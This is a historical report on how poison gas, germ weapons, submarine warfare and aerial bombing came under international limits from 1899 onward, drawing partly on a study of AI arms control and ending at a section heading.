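Of all the weapons of World War I, poison gas best fits the claim that catastrophe must come before control. It was new, it killed tens of thousands of people, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 followed. But most of the great powers had already banned gas shells before the war, when no army had a working one. The 1925 treaty also prohibits germ weapons, even though hardly anyone had tried them in war.

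### The ban of 1899

In the Hague *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, reproduced by the ICRC, the parties promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. They could still develop, make and store such shells. The promise applied only in a war between parties, and it lapsed for all of them once a country outside the declaration joined either side. The United States was not a party, so by its own terms the ban ended no later than April 1917, when the Americans entered the war.

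Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, cast the only vote against the proposed ban on gas shells. *The Peace Conference at The Hague*, an early history of the conference, prints his three reasons. First, he argued that nobody had yet tested a gas shell properly, so nobody knew whether it would decide battles or cause needless injury. Once somebody had produced such a shell, he said, "then, and not before", delegates could vote intelligently. Second, he said people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel, and every power now used them. Third, he thought it illogical to object to choking men with gas while accepting torpedoes that could sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred sailors.

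Mahan's argument counts against early rules of any kind, and he was partly right about gas, which turned out to kill a small share of the men it injured. But he left out the advantage of acting early. In 1899 no general staff had a doctrine for gas and no factory depended on orders for it, which surely made it easier for the other delegations to agree. Britain stayed out at first because it had made its vote conditional on unanimity. It joined on 30 August 1907, in a note now in the British foreign ministry's treaty papers (FCDO, 1907).

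The same conference also prohibited "poison or poisoned weapons" in land warfare, and that rule passed without discussion. Historian Jean Pascal Zanders's working paper *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), based on the League of Nations' archives, attributes the difference to how delegates thought of the two weapons. They saw poison as a natural substance from a barbarous past and gas as a product of modern science, so it did not seem obvious to them that the old rule covered the new weapon. Most lawyers today think it did. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* concludes that gas was probably already illegal in 1914, but both sides used it during the war.

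### Ypres

The first uses of gas in the war were small and mostly ineffective. French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August 1914 but gave them up when the gas drifted away in the open air. In October, German guns fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle, with no effect. In January 1915, the Germans fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, where it was too cold for the chemical to work. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes these early failures in detail. They did not discourage the German command.

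On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine into a light breeze. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops, many of them from North Africa, and the rest ran. It also injured some of the Germans releasing it. German infantry hesitated to follow the gas and did not exploit the gap in the line.

When Britain and France protested, Germany answered that the declaration covered only projectiles, not cylinders. Scharre and Lamberth accept that this was technically correct, but note that Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Germany had an arguable defence for the shells at Neuve-Chapelle, which also carried lead shot and so did not have gas as their "sole object". In June a semi-official article in a German newspaper, reproduced in Papers Past's *Defence of Use of Gas*, argued more broadly that the Hague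 rules were meant to prevent unnecessary killing, and that an army which may flood an enemy out of his trenches may also drive him out with stupefying gas. The article described the gas as stupefying, but the chlorine used at Ypres also killed soldiers.

Germany turned to gas for military and industrial reasons that had little to do with the law. The western front had not moved for months, and conventional artillery could not break it. General Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, later wrote that a superior weapon "had, therefore, to be found". Gas also appealed because it would not overload German industry. His government feared that France would get gas weapons first, partly because American newspapers had carried false reports of a French poison-gas shell.

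Britain released its own chlorine at Loos that September, and a change of wind blew much of it back over British troops. Both sides soon fired gas shells, which the 1899 declaration plainly forbade. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox, 2020) quotes a British corps commander, Sir Charles Ferguson, who thought gas cowardly but concluded that Britain had to use it too. Rudolf Binding, a German officer at Ypres, had predicted in his diary that the world would rage about gas and then imitate Germany.

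By 1918 the warring armies had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. The usual estimate is about 1.29 million gas casualties, including roughly 90,000 deaths. These figures are uncertain, partly because more than half of the deaths in the standard table are Russian and Russian medical records were poor. Doctors also never examined many of the men who died in the trenches, and nobody kept a consistent count of veterans whose lungs failed years later. Without the Russian deaths, the toll falls to about 35,000, which still meets the threshold for a catastrophe. Gas had little influence on who won, because troops with good masks usually survived it.

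### From Versailles to Geneva

The victors were not determined to abolish gas after the war. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make, possess or import it and required Germany to disclose how it had produced it, but the Allies kept their own stocks and programmes. In 1919 Winston Churchill, then war secretary, wrote that Britain was arguing at the peace conference for keeping gas as a permanent method of warfare, and that he did not understand the squeamishness about it. British forces used a new gas device against the Bolsheviks that year. Spain used several chemical agents against Berber rebels in Morocco from 1921 to 1927, according to The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015).

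Military officers were not keen on a ban either. In July 1920 Britain asked the new League of Nations' military advisers, all serving officers, about gas. They replied that it was cruel, but no crueller than other common methods if used only against soldiers, and that limiting peacetime production would not prevent its use in war. The book chapter *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) shows that the League's governing council condemned gas largely because the press had noticed that it was on the agenda.

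In January 1922 the great powers came close to making gas legal. A sub-committee at the Washington conference, which also produced the battleship treaty, decided that the only practicable rule was to protect cities and other large groups of civilians. It found that there could be no limit on using gas "against the armed forces of the enemy, ashore or afloat". This rule would have permitted the kind of attacks that had caused nearly all gas deaths since 1915. The American delegation refused to accept it. Its advisory committee had called for the abolition of chemical warfare, and Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, drafted an article prohibiting gas altogether. The other four powers accepted the article the next day.

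Root justified his article by citing the Versailles clause and the Hague rules. He wrote that the world had already justly condemned gas and that most civilised powers were parties to treaties against it. The Hague declaration therefore gave the Americans a precedent for a stronger rule, even though every major belligerent had ignored it.

The article never took effect because it belonged to a treaty that also restricted submarines, and France would not ratify the submarine clauses. The League could not invite other states to join a treaty that was not in force. Colombia suggested that the League write its own, but Norway objected that mankind could abolish war but not humanise it. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, kept the League working on gas by asking for an expert report on what chemical weapons might do in the next war. The experts delivered the report in 1924, but the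 League never officially released it. That same year, governments closed down the commission that had ordered the report, which left no League body working on gas.

The Geneva Protocol came out of a conference on another subject. In May 1925 delegates met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade, and Theodore Burton, the head of the American delegation, proposed to prohibit the export of poison gas. The proposal ran into trouble at once:

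- The chemicals were the same ones that factories used for medicines, dyes and farming, so customs officers could not have told a weapon from a legitimate cargo.
- States without a chemical industry complained that an export ban would leave them helpless against states that had one.
- The lawyers could not agree that international law prohibited gas in the first place.

On 27 May the military committee unanimously recommended leaving the question to a later special conference. On 5 June the Swiss delegate, Colonel Lohner, urged the meeting to do more. Burton then pointed out that more than forty states were already present and could simply adopt the Washington article. Most speakers agreed. The delegates approved the final text five days later and signed it on 17 June.

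If they had followed their own committee's advice, there might well have been no treaty before World War II. The League held a general disarmament conference in the 1930s that could have produced a complete ban on chemical weapons, but it had failed by 1934, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*. World War I had made some kind of statement against gas likely, but whether it became a treaty depended on a trade conference, a French objection to submarine rules and a Swiss colonel.

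The Protocol's ban on use binds its parties only "as between themselves". Zanders describes it as a contract that no longer applies once one side breaks it. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they joined, saying they would not be bound towards states outside the Protocol or towards any state whose forces or allies used gas first. In practice they had promised not to be the first to use gas against one another. They could keep stocks for retaliation, and the promise did not protect colonial peoples or rebels. The United States, which had supplied the text, did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

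Even this limited promise was only partly due to memories of the trenches. Cecil's main argument was that aircraft might drop gas bombs on cities, which had not happened in the war. Predictions of such raids by writers such as the Italian general Giulio Douhet frightened people who had never been near the front. The generals and naval experts, who had the most experience of gas, usually saw no reason to ban it.

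### Why the great powers held back gas in World War II

The number of countries preparing for gas warfare grew after 1925. According to The Trench, the share of independent states with offensive chemical programmes peaked on the eve of World War II. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each later stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Yet they hardly used any of it on the battlefield, even as they destroyed whole cities from the air.

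Some states did use gas in these years. Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Scharre and Lamberth refer to small amounts, but Chinese historians have counted about 2,000 attacks. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, and few of their soldiers had masks. Germany murdered far more people in gas chambers than any army had ever killed with gas, but these murders took place away from the battlefield and played no part in generals' military decisions.

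That pattern of victims suggests that fear of retaliation mattered a great deal. British planners intended to use gas if Germany invaded, mainly against ports the Germans had captured, where dock workers would have no protection. Each side expected the other to retaliate. Germany had developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders believed the Allies probably had them too.

The low military value of gas also helped discourage its use. Commanders hoped in 1915 that gas would end the deadlock, but by 1939 they knew it would not. Scharre and Lamberth regard this as the key difference between the two wars. Gas depended on the wind, was dangerous to handle, and forced the attacker's own men to fight in masks. It was especially unsuited to the fast campaigns of 1939–41, and armies that planned for such campaigns had not trained or equipped themselves to use gas on a large scale.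 The threat of retaliation seems to deter much more when a first strike would gain so little.

Neither deterrence nor the norm against gas is quite enough on its own to explain why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in World War II. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone cannot account for the non-use of gas, and that the norm has to be part of the explanation. Fear of retaliation did not keep the two countries from bombing each other's cities. This leaves the question of why both governments thought they should not be the first to use gas, when they did not treat high explosives or flamethrowers the same way.

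Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, begins his account in BackStory's radio programme *Rules of Engagement* with the Hague conference of 1899. He argues that the conference's declaration on gas mattered, even though the belligerents broke it, because it made gas a separate category before anyone could get used to it. New weapons usually provoke outrage and then become normal, as Mahan had said of firearms, but gas never did. Germany had to make excuses for using it in 1915, and even then no belligerent deliberately gassed enemy cities. In 1922 Root could treat the matter as already settled. The norm may also explain some of the unreadiness, since officers had less reason to plan around a weapon that their governments might forbid them to use.

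The norm against gas is easiest to see in the war against Japan, because by 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating against the United States, and gas would have been effective against soldiers in caves and bunkers. President Franklin Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, and American forces kept that promise at Iwo Jima despite heavy casualties. But in 1945 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, explains the proposal by arguing that leaders who feel bound by two norms at once, such as a ban on gas and a duty to save their own soldiers, can become ready to break the ban. Japan surrendered before it became clear whether the Americans would have done so.

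Fear of retaliation and low military value probably explain most of the restraint in Europe. The norm against using these weapons set a clear line, which helped each side recognise restraint in the other, and it seems to have mattered more in the Pacific. It did very little to protect Ethiopians and Chinese. An essay published by The American Legion (2013) attributes the taboo to legal bans, power politics and a tradition of non-use that "fortuitous bits of timing" helped along.

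World War I contributed to nearly all of these causes. Armies learned how to protect themselves against gas, generals saw how little it achieved, and states learned that an enemy would retaliate within months. This supports the "likelier" version of the catastrophe-first claim. But much of what they learned was that gas did not work very well, and such a lesson would not stop states from using a weapon that had just won a war.

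### The 1993 convention and the attacks since

For almost seventy years after the 1925 Geneva Protocol, states could legally own any amount of poison gas. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. The United States used tear gas and herbicides on a large scale in Vietnam and maintained that the Protocol did not cover them. Many other governments disagreed, and in the late 1960s the UN General Assembly passed several resolutions calling for stronger rules.

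During the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988, Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents, and in March 1988 it killed several thousand Kurdish civilians in a chemical attack on the town of Halabja. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used chemical weapons extensively. UN investigators repeatedly confirmed Iraq's attacks from 1984, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Iraq faced hardly any consequences at the time, partly because many governments preferred it to Iran.

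These attacks, not those of 1915–18, directly prompted a complete ban. The United States had proposed a draft in 1984, and Nonproliferation eLearning reports that the Iran–Iraq war sped up the talks towards the end of the decade. The thaw in the Cold War mattered at least as much. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors visit its sites at short notice, which it had resisted for decades, and in 1990 the two superpowers agreed to destroy most of their own stocks.

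Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and states signed it in January 1993. Its ban applies "under any circumstances", which removes the old right to retaliate in kind. It prohibits any toxic chemical that a state holds for anything other than permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine or protection. This avoids the need to list weapons, a problem the delegates of 1925 had been unable to solve. An inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks what states declare. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of agent, and on 7 July 2023 the OPCW certified that they had destroyed it all. By 2024 the convention had 193 parties.

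The weak point of the Chemical Weapons Convention is that states can leave weapons undeclared. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria joined in September 2013, weeks after a nerve-gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it kept part of its arsenal and went on using chlorine and sarin for years. In 2018, Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, a few months after the OPCW, which oversees the convention, had certified the destruction of Russia's declared stocks.

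Assad fell in December 2024, and in March 2025 the new Syrian government promised to help the OPCW find and destroy any remaining chemical weapons. Violations of the ban have also been alleged elsewhere. OPCW laboratories found CS, a tear gas that the convention prohibits as a method of warfare, in samples from the Ukrainian front in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine and several Western governments accuse Russia of using it routinely, along with the choking agent chloropicrin, and Russia denies this. In 2025 the United States also accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war.

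Outsiders still react more strongly to gas than to other ways of killing people. BackStory's programme noted that an American president threatened Syria over chemical weapons after conventional ones had already killed an estimated 60,000 Syrians. But an article in War on the Rocks argues that the norm against chemical weapons rests on a "hierarchy of victims", in which governments respond more firmly to an attack in Britain than to one in Sudan. Governments also responded weakly in 1936, when Italy was using gas against Ethiopians.

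Still, gas belongs in the upper left of the table, among the weapons that caused a catastrophe and then came under lasting control. The great powers kept the limit through World War II, their worst war, despite a strong temptation to break it. Most of the stocks are gone, and most violations since 1945 have come from governments fighting weaker enemies or their own people.

### Germ weapons

The Protocol covers germ weapons because Poland's General Kazimierz Sosnkowski proposed including them on 7 May 1925, immediately after Burton had raised the subject of gas. The drafting committee left his addition out, and on 8 June he gave an impassioned speech to have it restored. He said germs were cheaper than gas and easier to make in secret, and nobody could control where an epidemic spread. Burton replied that his instructions did not mention bacteria, but that the idea was so revolting that he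 would accept the amendment immediately. No delegate objected.

Poland's fear came from disease more than from weapons. Typhus, cholera and influenza had killed hundreds of thousands there during World War I and the fighting with Russia afterward, and Sosnkowski had commanded troops during these outbreaks. In his research in Polish archives, Zanders also found a political reason. The international press carried rumours of a Soviet germ programme in 1924 and 1925, and Soviet Russia was not at the conference. The little germ warfare that had actually taken place was all sabotage, and the best-known case was the discovery of vials of pathogens in the German legation in Bucharest.

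Few people expected much from germ weapons. The bacteriologists the League consulted for its 1924 report doubted that bacteria would survive the firing of a shell, and they struggled to see the use of an epidemic that would spread to civilians and across borders. The only method that worried them was dropping glass globes of germs from aircraft. So the delegates of 1925 gave up a weapon that no army knew how to use, as their predecessors had done at The Hague in 1899.

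The ban did not stop governments from developing germ weapons. Japan built a large germ programme in occupied Manchuria, killed thousands of prisoners in experiments, and spread plague and other diseases in Chinese towns from 1940. Estimates of the dead range from thousands to several hundred thousand. If the higher estimates are right, germ weapons also caused a catastrophe by this report's threshold. But the outside world knew little about these attacks, so public horror at them cannot explain much of what governments did next. After the war the United States gave the Japanese scientists immunity in return for their data, and when a Soviet court tried some of them in 1949, many in the West dismissed the evidence as propaganda.

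On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all germ weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His advisers had told him that these weapons were slow and unpredictable, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that a cheap means of mass killing would mainly benefit poorer states. Protests over the use of chemicals in Vietnam, and the deaths of thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah in 1968, made the decision more attractive. Nixon also repeated the promise not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the American stockpile of gas, which his generals still wanted for retaliation.

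Diplomats had by then separated germ weapons from poison gas because germ weapons looked easier to ban, and in 1972 states signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, had a veto. Scharre and Lamberth note that the Soviet Union was building its second generation of germ weapons even as it signed. The secret programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted the real cause in 1992.

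### What the war gave the gas ban

Inspectors verify the ban on gas but not the ban on germ weapons, mainly because diplomats negotiated the germ convention first, when Moscow would not admit inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention later, when it would. The number of people gas had killed does not explain the difference, because the gas ban had no inspectorate until that convention came into force in 1997. The weapons also differ physically. An army needs gas by the ton, while a germ programme can start again from a few vials in a building that looks like a vaccine plant. Talks on adding inspections to the germ convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it doubted that inspections would detect cheating.

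World War I helped the gas ban by giving every major army experience with gas. By 1939 each general staff knew roughly what gas could do and how the enemy would respond to its use. Nobody had comparable knowledge of germ weapons, and several governments did secret research to get it. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and they had no past war from which to learn that the effort would be wasted.

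The war also put gas on the diplomatic agenda, and germ weapons followed because of it, so they are a less independent case than they first appear. They still count against the "necessary" version of the claim, because states agreed to ban them without any widely known harm from the weapon itself, and nobody has established that a state has used them in war since 1945. The Soviet programme shows that the agreement did little to limit possession, so the case is strong evidence only for control over use.

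States abolished germ weapons on paper 21 years before they abolished gas, although gas had done far more harm in public view. Gas was much harder to give up because armies had large stocks of it, units trained to use it and plans that relied on it for retaliation, while most generals had never wanted germ weapons.

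## Submarines and bombing from the air

World War I persuaded most generals that gas achieved little but that submarines and bombers could achieve much. In 1917 German submarines sank merchant ships faster than Britain and its allies could build them. After the war, many air officers believed that a larger fleet of bombers could win the next war almost alone. Diplomats tried to limit both weapons in the 1920s and 1930s, but by 1945 navies and air forces had broken nearly all of those limits.

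### Submarines and the prize rules

The law of naval war before 1914 let a warship fire on an enemy warship without warning. With merchant ships it had to follow the prize rules, which take their name from the captured ship, or "prize":

1. Order the ship to stop.
2. Send men aboard to check its papers and search for contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy's war effort.
3. If they find any, seize the cargo or the ship and take it to port.
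4. If that is impossible, sink the ship, but only after bringing everyone on board to safety.

Unlike a cruiser, a submarine had too few men to put a crew on a captured ship and no room for survivors. It also had to surface to give a warning, which meant giving up its only real advantage, that nobody could see it. On the surface it was slow and fragile, and a merchant ship might sink it with one gun or by ramming it.

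Few people foresaw the problem. Russia proposed a ban on submarines at The Hague in 1899, but the delegates voted it down, and many of them thought submarines would only ever defend coasts. In 1901 the British admiral Arthur Wilson reportedly called submarine warfare "un-English" and suggested hanging captured crews as pirates. The Royal Navy acquired its first submarine that year and had more than Germany by 1914, according to the ICRC post on arms control.

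German submarines mostly kept to the rules in the first months of the war, but Britain was making it more dangerous for them to do so. It had begun to arm merchant ships in 1913, and Churchill told Parliament that the guns were "solely for defensive purposes". But the captains' instructions, which Scharre and Lamberth quote, allowed them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile and told them to open fire if one was clearly chasing them, even if it had not attacked. Britain also told them to ram submarines. In effect, it had turned its merchant ships into combatants while still claiming civilian protection for them.

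Britain declared the North Sea a military area in November 1914 as part of its blockade. In February 1915 Germany responded by declaring a "war zone" around the British Isles, where its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning. On 7 May the submarine *U-20* torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* and killed nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. The United States protested, and Germany ordered its captains to spare passenger ships. For the next year and a half Germany alternated between attacks and restraint, mainly because it feared bringing the United States into the war.

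In January 1917 German leaders decided to take that risk. The naval staff had calculated that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would have to make peace in about five months. The submarines sank about 860,000 tons in April alone, and roughly six million over the year. Britain survived by sailing its merchant ships in escorted convoys, and the United States joined the war in April. About 15,000 British merchant sailors died during the war.

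### The submarine treaties

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, where the naval powers limited their battleships, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France and others refused, arguing that the problem was how Germany had used them. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reports that the American public sent its delegation 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraints and 4,000 against.

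Elihu Root, who also drafted the conference's article on gas, wrote the compromise. His rules applied the old prize procedure to submarines, and a submarine that could not follow it had to let the merchant ship go. He also wanted courts to try violators as pirates, even if they had been following orders. France never ratified the treaty, so it did not take effect.

Britain again proposed to abolish submarines at the London conference of 1930, this time with American support. Japan and other states opposed it, and the conference instead adopted a shorter version of Root's rules, without the clause on piracy. A protocol of 1936 kept that version in force after the rest of the London treaty expired, and by 1939 more than forty states had accepted it, including Germany. Under these rules, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew "in a place of safety",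 which did not include lifeboats on the open sea, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

The protocol did not settle whether this protection still covered merchant ships that were armed or that reported submarines by radio. In *Execute Against Japan*, a history of American submarine policy, Holwitt (2009) argues that the failure to prohibit armed merchant ships made the rules impossible to follow. Lieutenant Hyman Rickover, who later built up the American nuclear submarine fleet, had already called the rules impractical in a 1935 essay, according to an article by the Naval Submarine League. He wrote that navies would have to abandon them, whatever the treaties required. W. Hays Parks, a military lawyer whom Watts cites, thought that Britain had never really meant the rules to be workable and was trying to make submarines useless after abolition had failed.

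Hitler ordered his navy to follow the prize rules on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. That evening a German submarine captain mistook the liner *Athenia* for an armed ship and sank it without warning, killing more than a hundred people. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and on 1 October announced that it had told them to ram submarines. Within weeks Germany allowed its captains to attack without warning if a ship sailed unlit near Britain or used its radio when stopped, and it kept adding exceptions until few ships were safe. In May 1940 Britain ordered its forces to sink all ships they met at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

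The United States went to war in 1917 largely over submarine attacks on merchant ships. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Holwitt's book, puts the order at 5:52 p.m. in Washington.

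Stark had prepared for this order well before the attack. *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup, 2010), another review of the book, describes a March 1941 memorandum that recommended unrestricted warfare against Japan. The navy's General Board rejected it, but Stark kept it. He knew the State Department would never agree, so he did not ask. Instead he privately told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the fleet in the Philippines, what to expect. No surviving document shows that civilian leaders took part in the decision.

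American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships. By Holwitt's figures, 27,000 of the 122,000 sailors in Japan's merchant fleet died, and hunger killed an unknown but probably very large number of Japanese soldiers and civilians. After the surrender, Japan's cabinet told its parliament that the loss of shipping was the greatest cause of defeat. Few weapons have had a higher military value than these submarines, which sank 55 percent of all the Japanese ships lost in the war with only a small part of the American navy's manpower.

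After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the 1936 protocol. But it did not base any of his sentence on those breaches, partly because the British had given their Skagerrak order and the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that his navy did the same in the Pacific. The protocol is still formally in force.

### Bombing rules before World War II

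States first restricted bombing from the air in 1899, when they agreed at The Hague to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Balloons drifted with the wind, so their crews could not aim. The delegates expected steerable airships soon, and the time limit let governments reconsider the ban once they had such airships.

France, Germany and Italy, the leading air powers, had accepted the ban in 1899 but refused to renew it at the second Hague conference in 1907. Each was making progress in aviation and expected to benefit from bombing. Britain had not joined the ban in 1899 but supported renewing it, because aircraft could fly over the navy that protected the country. The conference also extended a rule for land war to prohibit armies from attacking undefended towns "by whatever means", including from the air. Governments were left to argue over which towns counted as undefended.

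On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, threw several small bombs onto Ottoman positions near Tripoli, in the first bombing attack from an aeroplane. That year the French tyre manufacturers André and Édouard Michelin offered prizes to pilots who could hit a target from the air, because they wanted their government to invest in bombers.

A German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège in August 1914, missed its target and killed nine civilians. All the main belligerents were soon bombing cities. Germany's 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people. They did little military damage but frightened Londoners so badly that people spoke of "Zeppelinitis". In May 1915 the French air force attacked factories in Ludwigshafen and defended the raid by pointing out that the factories made the gas Germany had begun using at the front.

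A commission of lawyers appointed after the Washington conference drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them. The rules prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets. Crews could not attack even those if it meant indiscriminately bombing the people around them. Close to the fighting on land, they could bomb a town if they had good reason to think the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No bomber of the time was accurate enough for crews to make these distinctions in practice, since railway stations, ports and factories were in or near cities.

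At the League of Nations' disarmament conference of 1932–34, US President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing all bombers. Other governments objected that a country could convert its airliners into bombers. Britain also supported a ban but wanted to keep bombing rebels in remote parts of its empire. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference failed. In 1938, after German and Italian aircraft had destroyed the Basque town of Guernica and Japan had bombed Chinese cities, the League unanimously condemned the intentional bombing of civilians, but it had no means of enforcing the resolution.

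### How restraint ended, 1939–45

When war broke out in September 1939, Roosevelt asked the belligerents to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their enemies did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany was already bombing Poland, which had almost no means to retaliate, and argued that Warsaw was a defended city under the 1907 rule.

Against Britain, Germany was far more careful, and restraint gave way in stages:

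- **September 1939:** Hitler prohibited air attacks on the British navy unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but no targets on land.
- **May 1940:** German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. They killed about 1,000 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain then began to bomb oil plants, railways and factories in Germany, so inaccurately that its crews were in effect bombing the surrounding cities.
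- **Summer 1940:** Germany bombed British airfields and aircraft factories. Hitler kept for himself the right to order "terror attacks", as reprisals.
- **24 August 1940:** Several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night.
- **September 1940:** Hitler promised to "eradicate" British cities, and the mass bombing of London began.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that accident, miscalculation and anger led both sides to an outcome that neither had chosen. The stray bombers explain the timing, but they explain much less about the next four years. In July 1940, before any bomb had fallen on central London, Churchill wrote privately that only an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers could bring Hitler down. Britain had no army left on the continent, and it had spent years preparing a bomber force. In 1941 an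 official study of photographs found that only about one in three of the crews who reported reaching their targets had come within five miles of them. A city was the smallest target that British bombers could reliably hit at night, so in February 1942 the government made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main object of the campaign.

The death tolls rose as the bomber fleets grew. These are rough estimates, and the one for Warsaw includes people killed by artillery:

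| | Date | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | September 1939 | 25,000 |
| Rotterdam | May 1940 | 1,000 |
| Britain, in the "Blitz" | September 1940 – May 1941 | 43,000 |
| Hamburg | July – August 1943 | 37,000 |
| Dresden | February 1945 | 25,000 |
| Tokyo | 9–10 March 1945 | 80,000 – 100,000 |

Allied bombing killed between 350,000 and 600,000 people in Germany during World War II. The raid on Tokyo took place five months before the atomic bombs were dropped.

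### The rules of 1977

The first binding general rules for bombing land targets came only in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must aim at specific military objectives. They may not treat a city containing several separate objectives as a single target, which was the usual method in 1942–45, and they may not attack if they expect civilian losses to be excessive relative to the military advantage. The protocol also prohibits attacking civilians in reprisal, the excuse both Britain and Germany used in 1940.

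Memories of the war helped to produce these rules, but those memories had been just as strong in 1949, when states agreed the Geneva Conventions without comparable limits on bombing. By 1977, the war in Vietnam had renewed the argument about bombing. American aircraft had also used laser-guided bombs there, so an air force now had the precision to follow the rules and could destroy a bridge without destroying the town next to it.

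Compliance with the protocol has been uneven. The United States has never ratified it, although it accepts the ban on attacking civilians. Russia is a party but has repeatedly hit Ukrainian homes and power stations since 2022.

### Singer and Germain

Peter W. Singer doubts that peacetime scruples about weapons survive in war, and he bases his argument on the submarine. In remarks to the New York Times, reprinted in New America's *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (2016), he recalled how quickly the United States dropped its own rule on submarines after Pearl Harbor. He asked what a country does when submarines have become familiar and it is losing, and suggested that promises about robots might also be dropped in a different kind of war.

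Singer is right about what happened in 1941 but probably wrong about why. The American navy's planners had concluded months earlier, in peacetime, that Japan depended on its shipping and that submarines could destroy that shipping, so the navy was not abandoning a rule it believed in because it was losing. Losing countries do not always break their promises, either. Germany never used its nerve agents on the battlefield in World War II, even as it was losing, though it had bombed Warsaw while it was winning.

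Eric Germain, a French specialist in military ethics, wrote the ICRC post as a reply to Singer. He argues that World War I strained moral limits on weapons without erasing them, and that new weapons do not move steadily from rejection to acceptance. Belligerents kept justifying their air raids, as the French did when they bombed Ludwigshafen, though he concedes that they felt less need to as the war went on. He also cites President Woodrow Wilson's refusal in 1917 to let American airmen join bombing that served no demonstrated military need.

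Some evidence from the Pacific war supports him, though he does not mention it. The first American submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written permission to wage unrestricted warfare, much as pilots in 1914 had wanted written orders about incendiary bullets. In 1944 the navy reissued its legal instructions with the 1930 rule still in them, although its submarines had been breaking it for more than two years. Slade Cutter, one of the most successful captains, sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days, decided that it was wrong and stopped. When he asked his admiral for guidance, the admiral replied, "let your conscience be your guide".

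But other captains went on sinking fishing boats. In January 1943, after sinking a transport, Dudley Morton ordered his crew to fire on men in the water and in lifeboats. His superiors never punished him. Many of the survivors turned out to be Indian prisoners of war. Moral limits outlasted the rule, as Germain would expect, but by then they depended on each captain's character and protected very few people.

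Germain also suggests that the Americans justified their order by the immorality of Japan's undeclared attack as well as by military necessity. Some submariners did feel that way, but Stark's preparations show that this was not the reason for the order. Holwitt writes that the navy did not decide "on a whim or in reprisal".

Germain's point about the straight line holds for bombing, which states restricted in 1899, practised without limit by 1945 and restricted again in 1977. It does not hold for submarine attacks on merchant ships. The 1936 protocol is still law, but a 1994 manual by legal and naval experts accepts attacks without warning on merchant ships that are armed, sail in convoy or carry military supplies. In a major war, that could include most merchant ships.

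### Why horror was not enough

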